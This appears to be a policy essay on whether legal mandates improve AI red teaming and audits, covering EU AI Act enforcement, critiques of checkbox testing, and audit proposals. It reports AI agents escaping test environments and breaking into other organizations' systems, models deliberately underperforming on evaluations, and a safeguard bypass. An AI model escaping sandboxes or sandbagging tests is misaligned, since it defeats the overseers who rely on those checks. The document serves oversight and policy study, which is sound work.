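Article 55 still applies to Meta, even though it declined to sign the Code. A non-signatory has more freedom over who tests its models and how, but it must show that its method is adequate. If the Commission judges adequacy against the Code, declining to sign saves little work. A more lenient reading would let non-signatories do noticeably less.

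### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The Commission can now demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that gives misleading information or refuses access to its model can also face the fines described earlier.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that run it, and to everything the company's own employees can reach. It can order the company to switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. It can also appoint independent experts, who must declare their interests. In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears at first sight to have broken the law, it can keep a model off the market before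 opening formal proceedings. A company that receives preliminary findings gets at least 21 days to reply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the regulation took effect on August 10, and the Commission has five years from an offense to impose a fine.

Testers need deep access because they may miss a lot if they can only send prompts. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) cites a warning from the evaluation group METR that its tests of OpenAI's o3 were not robust against a model underperforming on purpose. Uuk, who works for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, welcomed the powers but wanted evaluation periods to match a model's complexity and risk, and the Commission to publish summaries of its findings. The final regulation's articles on evaluations include neither,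 so even the Commission's own testing could be brief, and outsiders might never learn how long it lasted.

### The first cases and the research exemption

The first companies to face these powers are OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories of the Code. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at each company escaped test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's attacked three organizations. The companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

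The Commission later sent further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials had requested information and were assessing the replies.

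Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The article cites lawyers who argue that these exclusions put the lab incidents beyond the AI Office's reach.

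There is also a reasonable case that the Act's duties apply before release. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that stem from "the development" of systemic-risk models, as well as from their sale and use. That word would have little effect if everything before release were exempt, though a company could reply that it refers to further work on a model already on sale. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exclusion also doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", and an agent that breaks into a live website has reached the real world. But the Act defines such testing in terms of planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape doesn't fit that definition well.

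A broad exemption would weaken the testing duty without abolishing it. The Commission could not punish a company for running pre-release tests carelessly, even if the tests harmed somebody. But once the company put the model on the market, it would still need an evaluation that reflected the state of the art, and the AI Office could ask to see it. A developer that used a powerful model only for its own research might have no duty to test it.

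### The least that each kind of developer could do

The table compares the duties of a signatory and a non-signatory that are releasing a new systemic-risk model.

| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Qualified staff, plus outsiders unless an exemption applies | The company's own staff may be enough |
| Time | Around 20 business days for most risks, or a good reason for less | No stated minimum |
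| Version tested | Includes the one with the fewest safeguards | Not specified |
| Results sent at release | Full Model Report | None unless the AI Office asks |
| Proof of compliance | Adherence to the Code | A case that its own method is adequate |

Suppose the invented developer signs the Code, and its new chatbot scores no higher than one it released in early 2025. The developer uses the old chatbot as the reference and invites no outside evaluators. A small, qualified team spends 20 business days running mostly automated tests for the four dangers. The team concludes that the chatbot falls below the developer's own danger levels even without safeguards, so it tries only a few attacks on the safeguards. The developer describes all this truthfully in its Model Report and publishes nothing. This is far more work than one afternoon, and it might be enough for a fairly weak model.

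If the developer doesn't sign, two of its engineers could spend a week running a current public benchmark and a free program that disguises forbidden requests. They would add the results to the Annex XI file, with a memo arguing that the method is adequate. The Commission has yet to conclude a case that would show how strictly it reads "reflects the state of the art," so a week of this testing may or may not qualify. The developer could release the chatbot in the meantime.

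Documents alone would let the AI Office quickly catch a signatory's crudest shortcuts, such as a missing report, unqualified staff or stale prompts. A non-signatory's file would reveal nearly as much, but the office would have to request it first. Half-hearted work by qualified people is much harder to detect, because neither 20 recorded days of testing nor a low attack success rate shows how hard the testers tried.

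To find out, the office would have to test the model itself. It has the legal power, but some observers doubt that it has the means. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, The Future Society and other groups point out that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and urge the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including evaluation results. Checking would require people who can invent their own attacks, because rerunning the company's prompts would mostly reproduce its result.

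## The case that mandates turn red teaming into reassurance and paperwork

A weak requirement may do little good, and some critics think it can also do harm by giving the public and the government a reason to stop worrying. They point out that red teaming has no settled meaning, so a regulator may have to accept almost anything a company calls red teaming. They also warn that people may take the record of a test as proof that a product is safe, and that a company's testers may spend time documenting tests instead of looking for flaws.

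Most of these critics want more AI regulation, and some ask for firmer rules on red teaming. The two most detailed critiques date from 2023 and 2024, before the EU duty began to apply, so their claims about what a mandate would do were predictions.

### A vague duty accepts almost anything

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University ask whether red teaming is concrete enough to regulate or is "a vague practice better suited to rallying than to rule-making". They studied public accounts of six exercises, 104 research papers, and the comments NIST received when it asked how to carry out its tasks under the 2023 executive order. In five of the exercises, companies tested their own models: Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The sixth was the public event at DEF CON.

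The researchers found no agreed definition of red teaming. Two of the companies tested for six or seven months before release, while crowdworkers and volunteers in other exercises spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some teams were handpicked experts, some were members of the public, and in some cases one language model attacked another. Methods in the research papers varied just as much. Some authors typed prompts by hand, some wrote programs that altered a prompt until the model complied, and some tampered with a model's training data. Any of these exercises would satisfy a law that required red teaming without further detail, and so would an afternoon of testing by engineers.

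The exercises also had no common standard for success. Most had a broad aim, such as finding "harmful" behavior, in the hope that testers would explore widely. But testers with little time sometimes kept to areas where attacks easily succeeded. A company can collect hundreds of these attacks and learn nothing about dangers that take longer to investigate.

There was also no standard for reporting. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful answers. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks from one of its exercises. None of the six accounts gave the complete cost. Some included crowdworkers' pay, but all omitted the cost of the expert teams.

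Companies made some of the same complaints to NIST. Google wrote that people often use the term red teaming "as a catch-all", which it called confusing and potentially counterproductive, and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, asked for global standards. But respondents disagreed about what a standard should contain. Google wanted "flexible" guidelines that called for external red teaming only "where necessary and technologically feasible", and did not explain how to judge feasibility. Mozilla and the Center for AI Safety, both nonprofits, wanted outsiders involved by default. So the vagueness probably has a political as well as a scientific cause, since loose wording is often the only kind everyone will accept.

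One reply is that drafters can make a vague rule more specific. Feffer and colleagues themselves suggest that the many interpretations of red teaming call for more "top-down guidance and requirements". At a minimum, they want each report to cover the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set in advance, what the developer did about the findings, and what other evaluations the model went through. They also offer a list of questions that drafters could use.

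NIST's second draft and the EU's Code of Practice came out after the paper and cover many of the issues it raises. The criticism therefore applies most to the 2023 White House texts and the text of Article 55 alone, and less to companies that sign the Code.

### A documented test is mistaken for a safe product

Security theater means measures that reassure people without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues object to offering red teaming as an answer to every concern about a model, rather than to red teaming itself. They say this "verges on security theater" because each exercise covers so little. A method that catches abusive answers may miss a model's willingness to write phishing emails, and experts in national security may find different problems than crowdworkers do. Red teams can't test for some of the harms people worry about, such as damage to the environment. If an official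 or a company presents red teaming as the safeguard against all of these, people feel safer about dangers that nobody tested for. The researchers limit this judgment to red teaming as public documents describe it, and accept that companies may do effective work in private.

Gillespie and colleagues observe that red teaming eases the fears of the public, governments and investors. When OpenAI announced its video generator Sora in early 2024, for example, it featured its red teaming prominently on the launch page. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) connects the charge of security theater to AI companies' wider habit of acknowledging a concern and then pointing to work already under way to address it. A mandate could make such reassurance more persuasive, because a company could add that its testing had satisfied the law.

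Friedler, Singh and colleagues, in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, explain why a red-team exercise can't justify that much confidence. Their policy brief, which the research institute Data & Society published in October 2023, sets out when the method works and when it fails:

| | Works when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | Everyone can agree that a tester has found one | The outcome is complex or disputed |
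| Openness | Outsiders have full access and the testers disclose what they find | The company closes the process and the system to outsiders |
| Role | It is one part of a broader assessment | People treat it as a seal of approval |
| Follow-up | The company has committed plans and resources to act on the results | The company lacks the plans, resources or will to act |

Red teaming cannot certify that a system is safe, because it tests the system only against the attacks that somebody tried. If the toxicologist had not thought of posing as a crime novelist, the chatbot would have passed its second round of tests and still given dangerous answers to anyone who did.

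The condition about agreed flaws is also harder to meet than it looks. It is easy to tell whether a chatbot has revealed a credit card number, but people can disagree about whether its answers are "fair". Feffer and colleagues found that 69 of the 104 papers they reviewed, about two-thirds, dealt only with disputed harms such as hate speech, where red-team results are hardest to interpret. Another 19 dealt only with harms that nobody would accept, such as leaking private data.

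### What 2,200 testers could and could not find

The DEF CON event of August 2023 shows that a red-teaming exercise can be large and public but still narrow. Friedler and colleagues report that more than 2,200 people, in 50-minute slots, attacked eight language models, including ones from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The organizers set 21 challenges, including making a model reveal a hidden credit card number and making it claim a qualification it did not have, such as a therapist's license. Every challenge drew more than 1,000 submissions, and judges accepted about half of all submissions as successful. The credit card challenge produced more than 1,000 successes.

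Because the organizers had fixed the challenges in advance, the event could not reveal "unknown unknowns", the dangers that nobody had thought to list. Some participants felt that it therefore wasn't red teaming. *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf, 2023) reports that the closing remarks included a broad discussion of whether the organizers should have used the term.

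If each participant used one full slot, the event produced more than 1,800 hours of testing, over 20 times the toxicologist's two working weeks. A developer that published those figures would look thorough, even though each volunteer had less than an hour and a fixed list of targets, while the toxicologist could follow a suspicion for days. To judge how good a test was, readers would therefore need to know what the testers were free to look for, as well as how many there were and how long they worked.

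The figure most likely to appear in a company's records is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that got a harmful answer, but it can mislead too. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes research on defenses that had let almost no attacks through in fixed tests. When attackers adapted to the defenses, more than 90 percent of attacks succeeded. Language models often grade the answers, and the review reports that one such judge's rate of missing harmful answers rose by up to 24 percentage points when the style of the answers changed modestly. A company could therefore report, in good faith, a very low success rate that resulted from outdated attacks or a lenient judge.

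The DEF CON event's use of fixed challenges is defensible because its organizers wanted to include people with no technical training. The challenges gave novices somewhere to start and judges something definite to judge. The event was also more open than red teaming in computer security usually is. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They credit such events with teaching the public how models fail, but object that the public can evaluate only systems that companies have already built.

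The critics' own evidence also gives a reason to require red teaming. In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, red teaming exposed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. A developer that tests only because the law requires it may still find a problem it would otherwise have shipped. The argument about false reassurance concerns what people infer from a test, and a rule could correct some of those inferences, for instance by requiring the published summary to name the dangers that the testers knowingly left out, as the paper recommends.

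It is also unclear how much false reassurance there is. Gillespie and colleagues present their essay as a set of observations, not the result of a particular empirical study, and Feffer and colleagues' evidence concerns testing and documents, not public opinion. Companies clearly advertise their red teaming, but that doesn't show that the advertising reassures people.

### Findings that nobody has to fix

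People who hear that experts have tested a model may assume that somebody fixed whatever the experts found. All six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied found problems, and none led the developer to withhold the model. The developers proposed or made fixes, but often published so little about them that outsiders couldn't tell whether the fixes had worked. Feffer and colleagues warn that red teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", in which a company cites the test as an assurance without giving details of what it found or fixed.

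The choice of testers contributes to this problem. A company's own staff may never recommend blocking a release because they have a conflict of interest, while outsiders may recommend it but usually have no power to block it. Weaknesses that academic researchers reported to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly persisted. In one exception, researchers made ChatGPT reveal some of its training data and told OpenAI 90 days before publishing, but OpenAI changed ChatGPT only after they published.

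Gillespie and colleagues also find it unclear how many of the problems that red teams identify get fixed, and note that the results of volunteers' work depend on the companies' goodwill. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, describe the missing step as a feedback loop. A company should track each finding, rank it by risk, act on it, and check that the repair has not caused a new problem. Without this loop, they write, red teaming is "merely a performative exercise", though they don't expect a company to fix everything. Because one weakness often affects several companies' models, they also want a shared system for reporting flaws and legal protection for people who look for them in good faith.

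They also think most AI red teaming happens too late, and that it should begin when a company first considers building a system, by asking whether AI is needed at all and what the system must never do. By the time a model is ready for release, its developer has already spent the money to build it and has a strong reason to treat any finding as something to patch.

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who do red teaming, manage it or study it. One of them, a tester at an outsourcing firm, described how this pressure can feel from inside. He recalled that managers at first liked his team's fabricated weather disasters, which they thought might attract social media traffic, but later became furious and ordered the team to stop attacking. He said they wanted the defending side to win. This is a single anecdote, and he did not connect it to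 any legal duty.

The six exercises are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers looked for public reports of red teaming, and a company that cancels a model after a bad test has little reason to publish a report. Developers that tested for months before release may also have had time to fix the worst problems, making cancellation unnecessary.

The criticism also fits the 2023 White House texts better than the EU Act, which requires mitigation as well as testing. Feffer and colleagues argue for a similar requirement, that a law making red teaming a condition of release include a procedure for dealing with the results.

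### Effort moves from finding flaws to recording tests

A mandate can avoid vagueness by requiring detailed records, but writing them for a regulator takes time that skilled testers, who are scarce, could spend attacking the model. The need for records may also influence which attacks they try. A list of 200 stock prompts is easy to record in a spreadsheet and rerun, whereas the toxicologist's improvised conversations were harder to summarize.

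Ren and colleagues warn that red teaming may turn into "procedural formalities", with resources going to process instead of real risks. They draw on organizational research suggesting that this tends to happen when outsiders find it hard to tell whether a practice works. Scholars of symbolic compliance have studied this pattern in other fields. Their interviews include one example of what such work might look like. A team of four at a major social media platform divides up a list of keywords to monitor. A log of this work would be easy to keep and would look complete, but a team member said that their discussions stay within the assigned keywords and have no broader goal.

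Records can also make people more guarded. Feffer and colleagues cite security researchers who warned in 2000 that red teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one may lead people to share less about possible weaknesses. Presumably, engineers are more willing to help a red team when a bad result leads to a repair rather than a fine.

Srivastava and colleagues, of the technology company Infosys, write that teams preparing for the EU AI Act "typically build a compliance pack per system". The pack contains the reasons for the system's risk rating, a description of likely attackers, plans and records of red-team tests, records of repairs, monitoring results, and a guide to handling incidents. Their review recommends this approach. It also praises NIST's AI risk management framework for turning red teaming from "clever hacking" into a governed discipline of measurement, though a critic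 could answer that clever hacking found the school nurse's story.

The compliance pack suggests that testing is organized around what a regulator will want to see, but it doesn't show that testing has become worse. The review gives no source for the word "typically" and no figures on how testers divide their time. It also discusses AI systems generally, and the Act doesn't require adversarial testing for many of them.

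Some of the paperwork is useful. The pack includes records of repairs, and according to the review, companies can expect to have to prove that their findings led to fixes and that they retested those fixes in later releases. This is close to the feedback loop that Majumdar and colleagues want. Friedler and colleagues also ask companies to disclose more of what red teams discover.

The developer needed the toxicologist's notes to retrain its chatbot on requests like the nurse's and to check whether the retraining had worked. If a rule had required the two engineers to state the age of their stock prompts and the version of the model they tested, their one-page memo would have taken a few minutes longer to write, and its reader would have seen at once that the test was nearly worthless.

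## The case that legal duties raise the quality of testing

Many advocates of compulsory testing share the critics' worry about empty compliance, and some have designed their proposals to prevent it. But they consider voluntary testing worse, because a company can cut it back or stop whenever it becomes inconvenient. They argue that a legal duty would make developers that test little do more, and would keep careful companies from losing time to careless ones. They also expect it to give companies' own testers more influence and to produce records that outsiders can compare.

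### What a duty could change

Sexton (2026) writes in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that under voluntary review "AI labs can walk away at any time". A legal duty would bind the developers least interested in testing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a careless company can make much the same safety claims as a careful one for less money, because customers can't see the difference.

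Some evidence suggests that voluntary promises are not enough. Wang and colleagues graded companies that signed the White House commitments and found that they fell well short of them. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessment involves only a few developers. Whether a law would do better depends on how much it requires.

AI companies' own statements and actions support the argument about competition. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that a company that spends longer on safety releases its models later, loses customers, and may lose the investors who would pay for its next model. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models and explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Thomas writes that OpenAI cut the time it spent testing before release.

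Companies that cut testing short have an interest in blaming their rivals, but competitive pressure is a plausible explanation. A common rule would remove the competitive disadvantage of careful testing if it bound all the serious competitors and covered the time-consuming part of the work. A rule that required only a test report would leave every company free to shorten the test. National laws also have limited reach. Brundage and colleagues name China as the most notable country that produces many advanced models but has little independent assessment.

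The argument that legal duties improve testing by companies' own staff rests mostly on reasoning about incentives. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or approve a model early so it ships on time. Testers can cite a legal requirement to resist that pressure. If the rule had demanded two weeks of testing on the release version, the two engineers could have told their manager that an afternoon was not enough. Thomas would go further and let a regulator set minimum testing periods and a minimum share of revenue to spend on safety. The spending minimum would directly protect the testers' budget, although a company could still spend the money badly.

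Comparable records would help other developers as well as regulators and customers. Brundage and colleagues argue that without shared assessments, a weakness common to several companies may go unnoticed until something fails. An auditor who works with several of them could spot it and spread the better practices. Cotra (2026) offers some firsthand support in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra, an evaluator at METR writing in her own name, says she often talks to researchers at AI companies who read rivals' reports for practical lessons, and that the reports usually lack the detail they need.

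The most direct evidence that outside testing makes models safer comes from government institutes. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found safety problems in models, and that the developers addressed them before release. Those developers had volunteered, however, so this is stronger evidence for outside testing than for making it compulsory. A company that lets in testers unwillingly may give them less help, but a company that now tests very little has more undiscovered problems for them to find.

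### Government vetting before release

Sexton's August 2026 memo proposes that no company should release a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable, in the United States until an independent evaluation has found it safe. Decisions to block a release would have time limits and be reversible where possible, and defenders of critical infrastructure could get a model before the public. Evaluators would consult the intelligence agencies, and oversight would continue after release.

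Under the proposal, a developer could not pass on good paperwork alone. If a government tester got the chatbot to give the school nurse's answer, the engineers' memo would not help the developer. But Sexton lists the qualities of a good vetting system without defining how safe a model must be to pass. A vetting office that lacked time or staff could also end up just working through a checklist.

Sexton compares AI with cars, medicines and nuclear technology, which he says the United States vets before they reach the public. Medicines fit the comparison better than cars, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards.

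Sexton's more telling example is Anthropic's model Fable 5. On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to the model worldwide. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had played no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Sexton objects that officials never systematically established that Fable 5 was more dangerous than other models, and he doubts they would have treated a similar report about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same way. He thinks the government already has a veto over releases and that a law would make the government use it predictably.

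CAISI, the successor to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, is one candidate for the job. Companies now submit models to it voluntarily. Sexton considers its $15 million budget too small for systematic assessment and wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year. A draft bill and a proposal from the America First Policy Institute include the same figure.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a basic outside audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that the deeper audits they recommend for the leading companies might cost $1 million or more each. If CAISI spent its entire budget on audits, leaving nothing for research or standards, it could pay for 25 to 50 basic ones, which might cover a quick check of each major release, or at most 15 of the deeper ones.

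Sexton acknowledges that a government vetting office has other drawbacks. Companies release new models every few months, while an agency such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to decide. A president could also use the office to block models for reasons unrelated to safety.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, includes a system of government-licensed private auditors known as independent verification organizations. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the secretary of commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model.

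Private auditors might work faster and be harder for the White House to control. But the bill would have the companies pay them, and Sexton warns that they could become rubber stamps. He also points out that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether a model should reach the public, which he thinks is the most important question. An auditor could therefore complete every required check without answering it.

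### A regulator modeled on finance

Thomas, a law student at Harvard, proposes that AI companies write binding safety rules for one another under government supervision. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American brokerage firms must join. It writes rules for more than 3,000 firms, inspects those firms, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves the rules and can change them. The industry funds FINRA's $1.3 billion budget.

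For AI, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every company above certain thresholds to join an industry body. Thomas suggests the Frontier Model Forum, which every major American developer except xAI has already joined. Each member would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors. Major rules would go through public comment and need the agency's approval within months. Smaller changes, such as an updated benchmark, could take effect immediately, but the agency could suspend them.

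In Thomas's example of how a rule might work, a new model scores above a set level on a test of biological risk, so its developer must run further tests and submit the results before release. If the results are poor, the developer must reduce the risk or hold the model back. A developer that skipped the process would face a fine and the suspension of its model. In a forum post about the article, *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, he gives red teaming by experts as an example of what the body could require.

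A FINRA-style body for AI could appeal to people worried about checkbox compliance because it could act quickly. When a list of attack prompts goes stale, people who know the field could replace it in weeks, whereas a legislature might take years. Funding is another advantage. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* argues that members' fees could pay for evaluators and testing equipment without a yearly vote in Congress.

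The idea gained powerful supporters in the summer of 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a plan for such a body on July 14, and three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one, according to Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the White House version, a regulator that would report to the SEC, according to an article in Lawfare. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also names Senator Dave McCormick as a supporter. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has described a version in which accredited evaluators test models before and after release, and a federal agency makes the final decision on whether to block one.

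Companies might write easy rules for themselves. FINRA has thousands of members, but an AI body might have a dozen, all rich and politically influential. Thomas replies that a dozen companies are also easier to watch, and that independent directors, whistleblower protections and an active agency would limit their influence. He adds that AI companies already shape policy through private lobbying, which a formal process would bring into the open.

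That is a fair point about the present system, but it doesn't show that the new body would set demanding tests. Members could also use the fast track for small changes to make a benchmark easier as well as harder. Much would depend on whether the supervising agency had enough technical staff of its own to notice.

### Third-party audits and their four levels

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to use nonpublic information to check AI companies' safety and security claims and judge their practices against standards. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, a nonprofit devoted to AI auditing. Some other contributors work for organizations that test AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional stake in the idea as well as experience.

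They would have auditors examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can give a false picture of the rest. A company might have a well-protected public chatbot and a riskier version that only its staff can use. An audit can also go out of date when the company changes a filter or connects the model to a new tool. The two engineers made a related mistake by testing an unfinished version.

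No audit can check everything, so Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels" that differ in what the auditor sees and what they must take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Time and rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states, including that its documents match its practice | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 |
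| 2: Moderate | Some of the models' internal workings; samples of training and testing logs; safety documents and decision records; staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Months; $1 million or more |
| 3: High | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works, nobody has tampered with the hardware supply, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Years; possibly several million dollars a year |
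| 4: Very high | Tamper-evident records of all computing, plus hardware inspections and unannounced visits by several separate teams | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat or broken well-studied encryption | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year |

A level 1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing turned up no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A level 2 auditor could rerun a sample of the company's tests and confirm that the company had followed its release procedure. This should expose a company that had reported only its most flattering results, but it might miss a secret training run, which a level 3 auditor would probably catch.

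Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought level 1 was achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-year with some investment. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be ready during 2027 but were unsure.

Even level 1 would make the engineers' shortcut risky. The auditor would run private tests on the chatbot with its filter on and off, so the outcome would not depend on the company's neat file. But the auditor might still miss the school nurse's story if nobody on the audit team thought of a similar disguise.

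### Safeguards against a "checkbox exercise"

Brundage and colleagues say auditing could become a "checkbox exercise" if its standards were poor. Companies could follow the wording of rigid standards and still miss the danger, while loose standards would let them shop around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping the goals of an audit fixed and letting the methods change as AI does.

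Under their plan, auditors choose their own tests and measures of success and can widen the audit when they find something unexpected. Companies agree not to look at the auditors' private test questions or train models on them without permission. Auditors follow a standard procedure for planning and reporting but leave room for improvised red teaming like the toxicologist's.

In each report, the auditor states the assurance level, what they could not examine, and the conditions under which the conclusions hold. If the company changes the model substantially, the conclusions lapse until someone reviews them. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavorable conclusion, which makes it harder for the company to benefit from hiding a weakness.

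Somebody also has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body modeled on the one that inspects the auditors of American public companies. It would set standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. One way to inspect an audit would be to have a second auditor repeat it with the same access, which could reveal a half-hearted search.

They are cautious about making all this compulsory. Their first recommendation for government buyers is to require audits of AI bought for sensitive uses such as health and defense. They see a general mandate as insurance in case market pressure proves too weak, and accept that it could burden developers without a matching gain in safety. They also point out that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards for an auditor to apply. An auditor who can only check a company against its own policy may have to report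 that the company complied, even if the policy is weak.

### What METR added to Anthropic's own account

METR's reviews show what outsiders can contribute when a company gives them private information. Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first level 1 audits. In August 2026, Anthropic published a longer assessment, its *Risk Report* (2026). According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report ran to 186 pages, and in it the company raised its rating of the danger from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low".

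METR staff then assessed that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They relied solely on the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and training.

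That difference matters because models are improving quickly. If the risk is low because a model's abilities are limited, a more capable model could be dangerous even with the same safeguards. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think the company monitored its models less effectively than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could therefore have accepted the correct rating but been too optimistic about the reasons for it.

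METR published a second, deeper review in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic supplied extensive private data as well as the report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but it found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

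Preparing records for outsiders can also help a company find its own mistakes. After its models broke into other organizations' systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and reported three incidents in July 2026. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of roughly 481 million transcripts, that found no other incidents as serious. The fourth incident would probably have stayed hidden longer if Anthropic had not been preparing files for METR.

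These cases are good evidence for outside scrutiny, although they concern a company's wider safety practices as well as red teaming. They are weaker evidence for a mandate, because Anthropic chose to cooperate. It could have vetoed the October review, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. A legal duty could take that choice away from a company with something to hide. Illinois's audit duty has not yet begun, so American evidence about compulsory audits will not be available for some time.

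### Few auditors, close to the companies

A mandate would require many more qualified auditors than now exist. Anthropic recently gave a team of six from METR nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors have, according to a Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026). Six people can investigate particular questions, but they can't examine everything that a large AI company does, let alone its competitors. Auditing also requires knowledge of biology, computer security and corporate management, and few people have all three.

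Brundage and colleagues propose training academic researchers, accrediting auditors, and letting large professional firms work with small specialist ones. They also advise governments to track how many audits the field can do well, because demanding more would encourage auditors to cut corners. This supports starting gradually, with the most capable developers first, since a law that suddenly required hundreds of audits could produce paperwork instead of careful testing.

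Independence is a harder problem. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, newsletter writer Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff, lacks real independence, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to decline the work.

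A statute could deal with part of this objection. If the law guaranteed an auditor's access, a company could not withdraw it after a critical report. The law could also require auditors to disclose conflicts of interest and to wait before moving between an AI company and a firm that audits it. But strict rules would exclude many of the people who understand the technology best. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which nobody with shares in a company may lead its audit, while recent employees can help with narrow technical tasks.

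Payment creates another conflict of interest, because an auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to please the client. Brundage and colleagues think that making the fee independent of the result is not enough. They want the field to move toward other ways of paying auditors before it grows much larger, and at level 3 they would forbid the audited company from paying the auditor. Experiments in other industries have tested how much it matters who pays.

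### Limited access and models that recognize tests

Most outside evaluators can still do little more than send prompts to a model, as ordinary users do. Companies often decide when evaluators test, what they test and how much they can publish. Readers could not see everything even in METR's deeper review. In a companion assessment of how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster.

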